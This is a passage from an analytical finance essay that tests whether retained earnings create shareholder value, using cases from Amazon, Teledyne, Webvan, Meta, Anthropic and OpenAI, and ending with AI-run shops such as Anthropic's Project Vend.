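| Second quarter | 1.3% | −2.4% | 5.7% |
| Third quarter | 2.7% | −1.1% | 6.6% |
| Highest quarter | 4.2% | 0.6% | 11.0% |

Earnings grew fastest when companies had retained the smallest share of their earnings. In a regression on data from 1946 to 2001, earnings growth was about 2.5 percentage points a year slower when the payout ratio was 10 percentage points lower. The relationship was weaker between 1871 and 1945 but in the same direction.

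One possible explanation is that managers with too much cash expanded their companies for the sake of size. Another is that managers hate to cut dividends, so they set them high only when they are confident about future profit. In that case the high payout reflects good prospects but doesn't create them. Arnott and Asness said their data could not separate these two explanations.

Temporary swings in earnings could by themselves make high payout ratios precede faster earnings growth. Suppose companies normally earn $100 and steadily pay $50 in dividends. If a recession cuts earnings to $70, the payout ratio rises to 71%, and earnings then grow 3.6% a year if they return to $100 over ten years. If a boom raises earnings to $130, the ratio falls to 38%, and returning to $100 over the same period means a decline of 2.6% a year. Arnott and Asness tested for this effect and concluded that it did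 not explain the whole relationship.

They also acknowledged that their 55-year postwar sample contains only about five separate ten-year periods, although the table appears to show many more because its periods overlap. Using five-year periods, which doubles the number of separate periods, gave a similar result.

Arnott and Asness's payout ratio counts only dividends. A company that replaces its dividend with buybacks appears to retain more, although it returns just as much cash to its owners. Buybacks also raise earnings per share by reducing the number of shares. A low dividend payout is therefore a poorer measure of retention in a market where companies buy back a lot of stock than it was for most of the period they studied.

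## Amazon: decades without a dividend

Amazon went public in May 1997 and has never paid a dividend. In his last letter as chief executive, its founder Jeff Bezos gave the offering price as $1.50, adjusted for share splits (Amazon, 2021). A 20-for-1 split in 2022 makes that equivalent to 7.5 cents today. Stock Analysis' *Amazon.com, Inc. (AMZN)* (2025) lists the shares at $216.37 on October 10, 2025, so $1,000 invested at the offering had grown to about $2.9 million.

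Few companies have made their shareholders as rich by retaining earnings as Amazon has. But for more than ten years, nobody could have applied the one-dollar test to its full record, because its total losses to date exceeded its total profits.

### Losses, thin profits and the cloud

Amazon's *2001 Annual Report* (2002) gives these figures for its first five years as a public company:

| $ million | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
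|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 148 | 610 | 1,640 | 2,762 | 3,122 |
| Net loss | 31 | 125 | 720 | 1,411 | 567 |
| Long-term debt | 77 | 348 | 1,466 | 2,127 | 2,156 |

By the end of 2001 Amazon had lost $2.86 billion in total. It covered the losses by issuing shares and by borrowing, mostly through convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares. The share price reached $91.50 in early 2000 and fell to $5.97 in the third quarter of 2001, a drop of 93%. People who bought at the flotation were still well ahead at that price.

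From 1999 to 2001, Amazon reported net losses of $2.7 billion, but its operations used only $341 million of cash. Much of the difference came from writing down the cost of companies it had bought and from its share of the losses at companies it had invested in. Owners had still paid for those mistakes. Over the three years, Amazon put $438 million of cash into other businesses, many of them internet start-ups. At the end of 2001, it valued its remaining holdings of this kind at $41 million in its accounts.

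Amazon announced a profit for the fourth quarter of 2001 and had its first profitable full year in 2003. Its reported profits stayed thin through much of the 2010s, and it lost money again in 2012 and 2014. According to Finspry's *Amazon.com Balance Sheet Analysis*, its retained earnings were only $8.64 billion at the end of 2017, twenty years after it went public.

One reason is that Amazon records much of its spending on new businesses as an expense, as companies usually do with development costs. For example, most of the cost of the satellite network it is building for internet access still comes straight out of profit, so it never appears in retained earnings.

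Profits then grew quickly, largely because of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and data storage over the internet. AWS launched in 2006, and its annual sales grew from $58 million in 2009 to $129 billion in 2025. Amazon's *Annual Report 10-K* (2026) shows that AWS provided 18% of Amazon's sales in 2025 and 57% of its operating profit. By then, Amazon's retained earnings had reached $250.5 billion.

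Amazon still had little spare cash to pay out. Its net profit for 2025 was $77.7 billion, but it spent $128.3 billion on property and equipment, and its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion. The Motley Fool's *Amazon Is the Only $3 Trillion Company That Has Never Paid a Dividend*, published in August 2026, reports that Amazon had not used its $10 billion buyback program since 2022. The other four companies worth around $3 trillion or more all paid quarterly dividends.

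### Running the test

The table applies the market-value calculation to Amazon's whole history, using the October share price for 2025.

| End of | Cumulative profit | Market value | Value created per retained dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −$2.86 billion | $2.2–4.6 billion | Cannot be computed |
| 2006 | Still negative | $14–18 billion | Cannot be computed |
| 2014 | Under $8.6 billion | Over $100 billion | More than $10 |
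| 2020 | $52.6 billion | About $1,600 billion | About $30 |
| 2025 | $250.5 billion | About $2,320 billion | About $9 |

In 2001 Amazon had no retained profit to divide by. It had lost a combined $1.98 billion in 2000 and 2001, while its market value had fallen by at least $16 billion from its level in early 2000. Because both numbers are negative, dividing the change in value by the loss gives more than $8 of value per "retained" dollar, which misleadingly looks like a strong pass. A spreadsheet that screened thousands of companies could easily make this mistake.

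The market value for 2006 is an estimate based on what Amazon paid for its own shares. Amazon (2006) reported buying 8 million shares for $252 million in the third quarter of that year, or about $31.50 each, and Amazon (2007) reported paying about $41 each early the next year. The company had recovered by then, but not enough to erase its old losses. Its free cash flow from 2002 to 2006 was $1.97 billion, which would have covered only about two-thirds of those losses even if all of it had been profit.

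The test gives an answer for a shorter window, the five years through 2006, at least if free cash flow stands in for profit. Amazon spent $252 million on buybacks and kept the other $1.72 billion. Its market value rose by between roughly $9 billion and $16 billion, or $5 to $9 for each dollar kept. The result depends heavily on the starting date. An investor who paid $91.50 a share in early 2000 was still down by more than half in 2006.

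Amazon passes the test in 2014 and 2020, but the size of the ratio means little. The market value reflected everything investors expected of Amazon, while the retained profit was small because Amazon had recorded so much of its investment as expenses. If Amazon had spent less on new projects and reported more profit, the ratio would have been lower even if its owners had done just as well.

By 2025 Amazon had retained enough profit for a sensible five-year test. Over the five years from the end of 2020, it retained a little under $200 billion, and its market value rose by about $720 billion. New shares, mostly issued to employees, account for between $65 billion and $140 billion of that rise. Excluding them, each retained dollar created about $3 of market value.

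Yet the owners earned only about 7% a year over that period, because Amazon was already worth $1.6 trillion at the start. Many could have done better in an index fund. Measured to August 3, 2026, the day Amazon's market value passed $3 trillion, the gain since 2020 would be almost twice as large.

Some of the profit in the 2025 figure was not available to reinvest. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, the AI company, and recorded large gains in 2025 when that stake rose in value. To pay those gains out, it would have had to sell Anthropic shares or borrow.

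### Counting everything investors put in

Most of these difficulties come from using profit to measure what the owners gave up. Amazon used money from shareholders and lenders for its early growth, so a fairer test counts all of it. In the next table, capital is the money raised from shares and long-term debt, plus any profit or cash flow the company has since kept. Because capital includes lenders' money, value means the shares and debt together, except in 2006, when it means the shares alone.

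| End of | Capital put in | Value | Value per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $3.6 billion | $4.4–6.7 billion | $1.20–1.90 |
| 2006 | $5.3 billion | $14–18 billion | $2.60–3.40 |
| 2020 | At most $159 billion | $1,632 billion | More than $10 |
| 2025 | $456 billion | $2,388 billion | About $5.20 |

The 2020 debt figure of $31.8 billion comes from Game Industry Library's *Amazon 10-K FY2021* (2022). The money raised from shares can't have exceeded the $75.1 billion that Amazon's accounts showed two years later. Much of this capital in the recent figures never arrived as cash, because when Amazon pays employees in shares, its accounts add the value of those shares to the capital that owners have paid in. That value belongs in the total because the existing owners gave up part of the company in exchange for the work.

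This version produces a result for every date in the table, but the 2001 result is uncertain because it counts the debt at the full amount owed, and lenders doubted they would get it all back. One of Amazon's convertible bonds had traded at about 44 cents on the dollar that January. If all the debt was worth that little, the range drops to between $0.88 and $1.53, so the company might have passed or failed depending on the day.

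The fall from more than $10 to about $5.20 is the more interesting result. Between 2020 and 2025, Amazon's total capital grew by at least $297 billion and the value of its shares and debt grew by about $756 billion, or at most $2.55 for each new dollar of capital. The newest capital still passed the test, but by much less than the average over the company's whole life, which includes the early money that built AWS and the online store.

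### The case against Amazon in 2001

Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, had been telling investors to avoid Amazon's convertible bonds since June 2000. His most detailed case, *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues* (Suria, Tung and Kim, 2001), is dated February 5, 2001. It argued that Amazon might run out of money, not that online shopping had no future.

Investors took comfort in Amazon's $1.1 billion of cash and securities. Suria and colleagues looked instead at working capital (cash and other short-term assets minus bills due within a year), which had fallen from $704 million to $386 million in nine months. The cash had held up only because Amazon owed more to its suppliers and other creditors.

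They expected Amazon to need about $440 million in 2001, more than its working capital: $140 million for operating losses, $130 million for interest, $120 million for equipment and $50 million for closing facilities. Suppliers would anticipate the shortfall and ask for faster payment, which would use up the cash sooner. Wal-Mart could cope with negative working capital because it was profitable and had about $4.5 billion of bank credit, but Amazon had no profits, no bank line and a very poor credit rating. On these assumptions, Amazon's cash and securities would fall to $125 million by the end of the year.

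Amazon's spending record also supported the sceptics. From 1998 to 2000 it had lost 31 cents on operations for every dollar of sales. Several of its internet partners, including Pets.com, had gone bankrupt. Amazon had also admitted in an official filing that its inventory and accounting systems were poorly integrated and took a lot of manual work to reconcile.

The forecast was far too low. Amazon ended 2001 with $997 million of cash and securities. It spent only $50 million on equipment, and its debts to suppliers fell by $41 million instead of the projected $230 million. Amazon also raised about $100 million by selling shares. To their credit, Suria and colleagues had listed a large cut in equipment spending and an injection of new capital among the things that could prove them wrong.

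Their fear about suppliers had some basis, though. Andy Jassy, Bezos's successor as chief executive, recalled in a letter published by Amazon (2023) that the company had to get letters of credit, which are bank guarantees of payment, to buy its holiday inventory in 2001.

Amazon had also been lucky with its timing. In February 2000, weeks before internet shares began to collapse, it borrowed €690 million by selling convertible bonds in Europe, which brought in about $680 million. Without that money, its working capital at the end of 2001 would have been roughly minus $400 million instead of plus $287 million. If Amazon had tried to borrow a few months later, it could have failed with the same managers and the same business plan.

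### What an observer could have known

In his 1997 letter to shareholders, Bezos said Amazon would judge itself first by its growth in customers and revenue, how often customers came back, and the strength of its brand. In a year, the number of customer accounts had risen from 180,000 to 1.5 million, and the share of orders from repeat customers had risen from 46% to 58%.

None of this showed whether the growth was good for owners. A shop that sold dollar bills for 90 cents would also attract new customers quickly and keep them coming back, but it would lose money on every sale. In the letter, Amazon promised to drop investments that failed to earn an acceptable return and to explain its bold decisions so that shareholders could judge them, but any ambitious manager could have made the same promises.

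In his shareholder letter for 2001, Bezos argued that a share is worth the future cash flow it represents, so shareholders should watch cash flow per share. He gave them targets they could check, saying Amazon planned to produce positive free cash flow in 2002 and to limit the net growth in shares from employee stock options to an average of 3% a year.

Amazon's free cash flow per share rose from 31 cents in 2002 to $1.11 in 2006. Free cash flow was $135 million in 2002 and $346 million in 2003 (Amazon, 2004), $477 million in 2004 and $529 million in 2005 (Amazon, 2006), and $486 million in 2006 (Amazon, 2007). The number of shares, including those promised to employees, hardly changed, going from 433 million at the end of 2002 to 436 million at the end of 2006.

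Free cash flow is an imperfect measure too. It leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares, which at Amazon came to $19.5 billion in 2025, more than that year's free cash flow. It also rises whenever a company takes longer to pay its bills.

Amazon gets a good deal of cash by collecting from customers, whose credit card payments arrive within days, before it pays suppliers. In 2001 it sold through its inventory about sixteen times, so an item typically spent about 23 days in stock. At the end of that year it owed suppliers $445 million and held only $144 million of inventory, which means suppliers were in effect lending it the money to grow, without interest.

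This is an advantage for a growing retailer, but Suria and colleagues had seen a danger in the same figures. If sales fall or suppliers demand faster payment, the cash flows back out. The arrangement helps owners only if the sales are profitable, and in early 2001 Amazon's weren't yet.

Bezos's own shareholding was also ambiguous. As the largest shareholder, he stood to lose more than anyone if Amazon wasted its money, but the founders of many failed internet companies had large stakes too. A bigger stake can also protect managers as well as motivate them, as Gugler and colleagues found. And Bezos was selling some shares. In April 2001 the American securities regulator asked Amazon for documents about his sales on February 2 and February 5, the date of Suria's paper. Amazon said it was cooperating. By 2021 other people owned more than seven-eighths of the company.

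Amazon closes operations, which a company that expands for its own sake should be reluctant to do. In January 2001 it shut a warehouse in Georgia and a customer service center in Seattle. Jassy's letter for 2022 has a longer list, including Amazon's bookstores, its "4 Star" shops, a health-care service called Amazon Care and some newer devices. Amazon also cut 27,000 office jobs. The letter sets out the questions Amazon asks before investing, starting with whether the idea could become big and earn a reasonable return on capital.

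These closures are some evidence of discipline. But Amazon made them in hard times, when most companies cut back, and the letter doesn't give the amount lost on each. An owner can't tell from the list whether the surviving projects were earning enough to cover the losses on the closed ones.

In February 2001, an investor using public information would have found it very hard to distinguish Amazon from its failing rivals. The best sign was its gross margin, the share of sales left after paying for the goods and their delivery, which had risen from 18% in 1999 to 24% in 2000. So Amazon was not simply increasing sales through ever bigger discounts. But a better margin would not have saved it if it had run out of cash that autumn.

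By early 2004 the evidence was much stronger. Amazon had produced two years of growing free cash flow while adding customers, without needing to issue new shares. Waiting for this evidence cost investors little. Even someone who bought at $41 in early 2007, after five years of positive free cash flow, had made more than a hundred times their money by October 2025.

Judging Amazon by that return again relies partly on hindsight, because its cash flow in 2006 came from retail. That cash flow showed that Amazon would survive and that its managers could run a business at a profit, but not that AWS, then a few months old, would one day earn most of the company's profit. Jassy recalls that in 2008, people inside and outside Amazon questioned why a retailer was putting so much money into computing. At a planning meeting for AWS in 2014, a senior leader asked, "Tell me again why we're doing this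 business?" Outsiders knew even less, since Amazon didn't publish AWS's profits separately until 2015.

### The bet on AI

Amazon is now making a far larger investment, and nobody yet knows how it will turn out. In his letter on 2025, Jassy told shareholders that Amazon would spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, mostly because of AI. In July he raised the 2026 figure to $220 billion.

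Jassy says AWS has to pay for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them. When spending grows faster than sales, free cash flow therefore falls, even if every project is a good one. He says AWS went through the same cycle in its first period of rapid growth, and that Amazon liked the results.

He also says that Amazon isn't investing "on a hunch". Customers had already committed to a substantial part of the capacity that AWS would build in 2026, and OpenAI alone had promised to spend more than $100 billion. By early 2026, AWS was selling AI services at an annualized rate of over $15 billion. Jassy also expects Amazon's own AI chips to save it tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending.

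Later results support his view of demand. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales in the third quarter were 39% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth in nearly five years, and that AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Customers' outstanding orders reached $578 billion, about three years of sales at the current rate, according to an account of the earnings call on a Chinese financial news site (鲍, 2026). Jassy expects growth of over 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

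Over the same twelve months, Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion. The company spent more than its operations brought in and covered the difference from savings or borrowing, so a test of retained profit alone would now leave out some of the money Amazon is spending. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the shares fell 7% in after-hours trading as investors worried about the cash outflow and Amazon's main retail business.

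The results so far don't settle the matter, because a rough estimate of the return depends heavily on which year's spending is used. AWS's operating profit in the third quarter was $6.4 billion higher than a year earlier, which comes to about $26 billion over a full year, or $21 billion after tax at Amazon's 2025 rate. Amazon as a whole spent about $116 billion on property and equipment in the year to September 2025 and about $211 billion in the following year. The extra profit is a return of about 18% on the earlier year's spending, or about 10% on the later year's.

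Jassy's account of the delay supports the first figure, but neither figure is reliable. Some of the spending went to warehouses or to replacing old equipment, which makes the return look too low. But AWS would have grown somewhat without AI, and the equipment Amazon has bought doesn't reduce profit until it goes into service, both of which make the return look too high.

Whether the spending passes the test also depends heavily on how long the chips last. Jassy says data center buildings last more than 30 years, but chips and servers only five or six. If owners require a 9% return, $100 spent on a building that lasts 30 years has to bring in just under $10 a year after running costs and tax, while $100 spent on chips that last six years has to bring in about $22. If better chips make them worthless after four years, that income has a present value of only $72, and the investment fails the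 test even if customers used every chip from the day it was installed.

The orders also carry a risk, because the customers may not be able to pay for them. According to Jassy's letter, OpenAI's revenue was nearly $30 billion a year, and its commitment to AWS was more than three times that amount. This will not be a problem if AI companies keep growing as they have, but if their growth slows, Amazon could be left with equipment that loses value much faster than the excess warehouses it built during the pandemic.

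Jassy expects AWS to earn money in 2027 and 2028 from much of its 2026 spending. Owners will be able to measure the return better in those years. However, Amazon plans to raise its spending significantly again in 2027, and each increase will make the latest results look worse than they may turn out to be.

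## Other companies that paid nothing out

Amazon's record shows how much a company can do with its owners' money, but not how often that happens. People study Amazon partly because it succeeded. In 1999 an investor could have bought shares in many other internet companies that paid nothing out and promised to become huge, and most of them are now largely forgotten. A fair estimate of how well retention works has to include the failures.

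### How few companies produce the gains

Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, has measured the lifetime results of American common stocks listed since 1926. He defines the wealth a company created as the difference in dollars between what its shareholders ended up with and what they would have had in one-month Treasury bills, very short loans to the US government. The measure allows for dividends, buybacks and new share issues, as the financial writer Steve LeCompte explains, so a company gets credit for cash it paid out.

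Suppose a company lists at a value of $1,000 million, pays nothing out, and is worth $1,200 million ten years later. If Treasury bills paid 3% a year, the same money would have grown to $1,344 million, so the company has destroyed $144 million of wealth even though its shares rose by a fifth. If it had also paid out $50 million at the end of each year, and the owners had put that in Treasury bills, they would have another $573 million, and the company would have created $429 million of wealth.

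In the data to 2016, the best thousand or so stocks, about 4% of the total, accounted for all of the net gain. The other 96% together only matched Treasury bills, according to *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* from the W. P. Carey School of Business. Three more years of data did not change the results much. Bessembinder (2020) found in *Wealth Creation in the U.S. Public Stock Markets 1926 to 2019* that 57.8% of stocks had reduced their shareholders' wealth.

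His latest update, the March 2026 paper *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, runs to the end of 2025 and puts the net gain at about $91 trillion. Of 29,081 companies, 1,082, or 3.7%, account for all of it, and 46 account for half. About 59% of the companies left their shareholders with less than Treasury bills would have. Robin Powell points out that the market took 91 years to create the first $42.61 trillion and nine more to create the next $48.36 trillion.

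A measure in dollars gives most weight to companies that are very large today. A 10% gain at a $3 trillion company adds $300 billion, while a company that grows from $100 million to $10 billion adds $9.9 billion. The share of companies that failed to beat Treasury bills counts every company equally, so it is more useful here. Treasury bills are a low hurdle because they return much less than most shareholders require.

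Bessembinder's totals don't separate companies that retained their profits from companies that paid them out, so they can't show that retention caused the failures. But investors can use them as a starting point for judging managers who ask for patience. Before looking at the business, an investor should assume its shares are more likely than not to do worse than Treasury bills.

### Teledyne bought back nearly all its shares

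Teledyne, an American conglomerate that Henry Singleton co-founded in 1960, paid no dividend until 1987. During the 1960s its shares often traded at more than 25 times yearly earnings, and Singleton used them to buy about 130 companies. He stopped buying companies when the share price fell at the end of the decade. From 1972 to 1984 he spent about $2.5 billion buying back Teledyne's shares and retired some 90% of the company's stock.

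A company that buys its shares at 8 times earnings spends $8 to secure $1 of yearly profit for the remaining owners, a return of 12.5%. At 25 times earnings, the return is only 4%. Singleton had issued shares when they were expensive and bought them back when they were cheap. William Thorndike calculated in *The Outsiders* (2012) that Teledyne's shareholders earned 20.4% a year from 1963 to 1990, compared with 8.0% for the S&P 500.

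Teledyne returned billions of dollars to its owners through buybacks. Buybacks are a form of payout, so Teledyne doesn't prove that a company can serve its owners without paying them anything, though writers often cite it as proof. Singleton retained money while he had good uses for it and bought back shares when that was the best use, which is roughly consistent with the one-dollar test. Owners who sold to him early did much worse than those who kept their shares.

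Thorndike also picked Teledyne for his book because its returns were outstanding. The case shows that paying no dividends can work when a very good investor runs the company, but an owner in 1965 had little way of knowing that Singleton was one.

### Webvan built before it knew

Webvan, a Californian online grocer, began deliveries in June 1999 and sold shares to the public that November at $15 each. The market valued it at about $8 billion at the end of its first day of trading. It had raised roughly $800 million by then, so each dollar investors had put in was apparently worth $10. In July 2001 Webvan shut down and filed for bankruptcy, and its shareholders lost everything.

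Webvan's big automated warehouses would fill each order cheaply only if enough orders came in. In July 1999, a month after opening its first warehouse, Webvan agreed to a contract worth about $1 billion with the engineering company Bechtel to build up to 26 more. Too few customers came, and in 2000 Webvan lost $453 million on sales of $178 million, or about $2.54 for every dollar of sales. Amazon lost 51 cents per dollar of sales that year.

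Webvan never had any profit to retain, so the original form of the test could not have revealed the problem. The share price was misleading until it was too late. The best evidence would have been the first warehouse's results after a year or two of operation, showing how many orders it filled and whether they covered the costs of running it and paying for the building. Webvan committed to the other warehouses before those figures could have existed.

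### Meta's advertising profits and Reality Labs

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a harder case. Its shares sold for $38 when it listed in May 2012 and for about $660 at the end of 2025, so its owners have done extremely well. Over the same period it has spent a fortune on Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Meta publishes the division's results separately, with figures going back to 2019:

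| $ billion | Operating profit from apps | Operating loss at Reality Labs |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 39.3 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 56.9 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 42.7 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 62.9 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 87.1 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 102.5 | 19.2 |

The losses come to about $88 billion, or 21% of what the apps earned. This is like the case Buffett described of a superb core business hiding the poor results of a weak one, except that here the owners can see those results. If the owners could have earned 9% a year elsewhere, the money would have grown to about $108 billion by the end of 2025. To be worth that much, Reality Labs would have to earn almost $10 billion every year from then on. Its total sales in 2025 were about $2.2 billion.

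Meta has a serious argument for the spending. Its apps run on phones whose software Apple and Google control, and Meta estimated that a change to Apple's privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion of sales in 2022 alone. If glasses replace phones, owning the device could be worth a great deal, and some of the benefit would appear in the advertising business rather than Reality Labs. But nobody outside Meta can reliably estimate this benefit, and a manager can claim a similar one for almost any project.

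In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, told investors that he expected Reality Labs to lose about as much that year as in 2025. He thought losses would probably peak in 2026 and then fall gradually. If he was right about 2026, the division's total losses will reach about $107 billion by the end of the year.

### When the founder has the votes

An American company's directors decide whether to pay a dividend. Shareholders who want one can replace the directors, but only if they have enough votes. Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. If nobody else holds ten-vote shares, a founder needs only about 9.1% of the stock to outvote everyone else. Zuckerberg has roughly 13% of the stock and 60% of the votes, so he would win even if all the other owners voted against him.

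In October 2022, after Meta's shares had fallen by more than half in a year, the investment firm Altimeter, one of its shareholders, published a letter urging Meta to cut its staff costs by a fifth and limit its spending on Reality Labs to $5 billion a year. Two weeks later, Meta dismissed 11,000 people. Zuckerberg gave way on costs in general but kept Reality Labs, the project he cared about, and it lost $16.1 billion in 2023, more than in any previous year.

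Larry Page and Sergey Brin similarly control Alphabet, Google's parent company, with a little over half of the votes between them. In 2014 Google also created shares with no votes, which let it pay employees in stock without weakening the founders' control.

Meta paid its first dividend in March 2024, almost twelve years after it listed, and Alphabet paid its first in June 2024, almost twenty years after Google listed. The owners did not force either decision. Both companies were already returning cash through share buybacks, which Alphabet began in 2015 and Meta in 2017. In 2024 Alphabet spent about $62 billion on buybacks and $7 billion on dividends.

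Courts can order a company to pay a dividend, but they very rarely do. In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the Ford Motor Company, stopped its special dividends to pay for expansion, and said he wanted to spread the benefits of the business to workers and customers. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10%, sued. In 1919 Michigan's highest court made the company pay out about $19 million, but it refused to stop the expansion because judges are not business experts. A founder who says that every retained dollar is for the owners' long-run profit is therefore fairly safe from such an order.

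Outside owners have much more power over a company that needs their money than over one that can pay for its own growth. WeWork, which rented out shared offices, lost $1.9 billion in 2018, and private investors valued it at $47 billion in early 2019. It planned to list that year with founder's shares that carried twenty votes each. Investors were reluctant to buy, and within weeks WeWork had withdrawn the offering and its founder, Adam Neumann, had stepped down as chief executive despite his votes.

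### Anthropic

AI developers are now making far larger bets than Webvan did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. The basic offering raised a record $81.34 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced a total of $119.5 billion, including extra shares and a private sale to seven technology companies. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company kept about $117 billion of this after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold.

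Anthropic has no plans to pay dividends in the near term, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026).

So far Anthropic has used surprisingly little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, estimates that the company had raised $141 billion before its IPO and still had $131 billion. In 2025 it had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing, according to Reuters' account of a draft prospectus, which Dina (2026) summarizes in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, revenue was $17 billion and expenses were $17.5 billion.

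Anthropic's biggest spending is still to come. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts its commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months from the end of September. The earlier draft listed a smaller total, about 80% of which Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity. The company describes investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", which Collins (2026) quotes in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*.

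Reported profit is even less useful here than it was at Amazon. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025 and $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but most of this came from how it accounted for a type of debt, not from spending. It had raised money through notes that convert into shares. When the estimated value of the shares rose, the accounts showed a larger debt to the noteholders and counted the increase as a loss. The older shareholders did give up something, because the noteholders would receive valuable shares cheaply, but the reported loss grew as Anthropic's prospects improved.

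Counting all the money investors have put in works better. The total is $258 billion, the sum of the $141 billion and the $117 billion. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), or about $5.80 for each dollar invested. Amazon's figure for 2025 was about $5.20. But Amazon had large profits, while Webvan reached $10 per dollar on its first day of trading with almost none.

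At a required return of 9%, $135 billion a year forever is worth $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was 15% of revenue, or about $10 billion at an annual rate, before the cost of paying employees in shares. Nearly all of the $5.80 therefore depends on a forecast of higher profits. The forecast may be a good one, since revenue was about twelve times its level a year earlier, but the new money has not yet produced those profits.

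The public can do little if the forecast turns out wrong. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. The general vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the other four. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the stock, mostly in non-voting shares.

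The founders' special share has no claim on profits, so their votes are separate from their financial stake. In Europe, Gugler and colleagues found much lower returns on investment where control exceeded ownership. The trust exists partly to guard against misuse of that control, but it isn't meant to get owners the best return. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public's. They could knowingly spend a dollar on something worth 60 cents to the owners and still be doing their duty. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares for this reason.

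Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, expects shareholders to watch whether Anthropic can stop needing constant new capital. If it can, that would be good news about the business, but it would also remove the shareholders' main source of influence.

### OpenAI

Much less is public about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, used up about $8 billion of cash, and planned to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. In early December, EconoTimes described a stock market listing as only a possibility and reported that OpenAI had lowered its target for a private valuation to $1.25 trillion. A private company does not have to publish a dividend policy, and OpenAI has shown no sign of wanting to pay a dividend.

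The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's directors. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the stock and Microsoft about 27%, so Microsoft owned slightly more but had less control. But formal control may matter less than it seems. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and that he was back four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Those investors had no right to choose the board, but OpenAI's need for their money and for its staff was enough to bring him back.

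### What the owners of an AI developer would need to see

In a 2025 interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested judging such companies by treating each model as a separate business. In his simplified example, a developer spends $100 million to train a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the developer also spends $1 billion on a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 the developer spends $10 billion on a third. The company reports losses of $100 million, $800 million and $8 billion in those three years, although each of the first two models has brought in twice what it cost.

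The argument correctly explains how a good developer could report growing losses, but the outcome depends heavily on the last model. If the third model brings in only $5 billion, the developer has spent $11.1 billion and received $7.2 billion. The first two models passed the test easily, but the owners are still $3.9 billion worse off because nine-tenths of the money went into the third.

To apply the test, owners would need to know what each model cost to develop, including failed attempts, what it earned after the cost of running it for customers, and how long it earned money before a newer model replaced it. Company-wide totals mix the income from last year's model with the cost of developing next year's. The developers' own models now also do some of the research, which makes the two even harder to separate.

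How long a model keeps earning could easily decide the result. Suppose a model costs $10 billion and earns $8 billion in its first year, $4 billion in its second, and nothing after that. At a required return of 12%, each dollar spent is worth $1.03. If competition halves the second year's income, each dollar is worth 87 cents. Anthropic has already faced some of this pressure. Price cuts on new models and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before, according to Nolan.

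## What changes when AI systems run the firm

At today's AI developers, people still sign the accounts and decide what to build. In an AI-run firm, the system that spends the retained money might also produce most of the evidence used to judge that spending. No large company works this way yet, but AI systems already run a few small shops and many simulated ones, and the results suggest how they handle other people's money.

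### AI shopkeepers so far

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic instructed Claude to make a profit, and Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, supplied the goods and stocked the shop.

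The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. Its steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid.

Anthropic then gave the shop newer models, software that showed what each item had cost, and a second AI as chief executive. Its follow-up report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), found that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. But the shop was still easy to exploit. According to Futurism, when it operated in a newspaper's offices, it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke after starting with $1,000.

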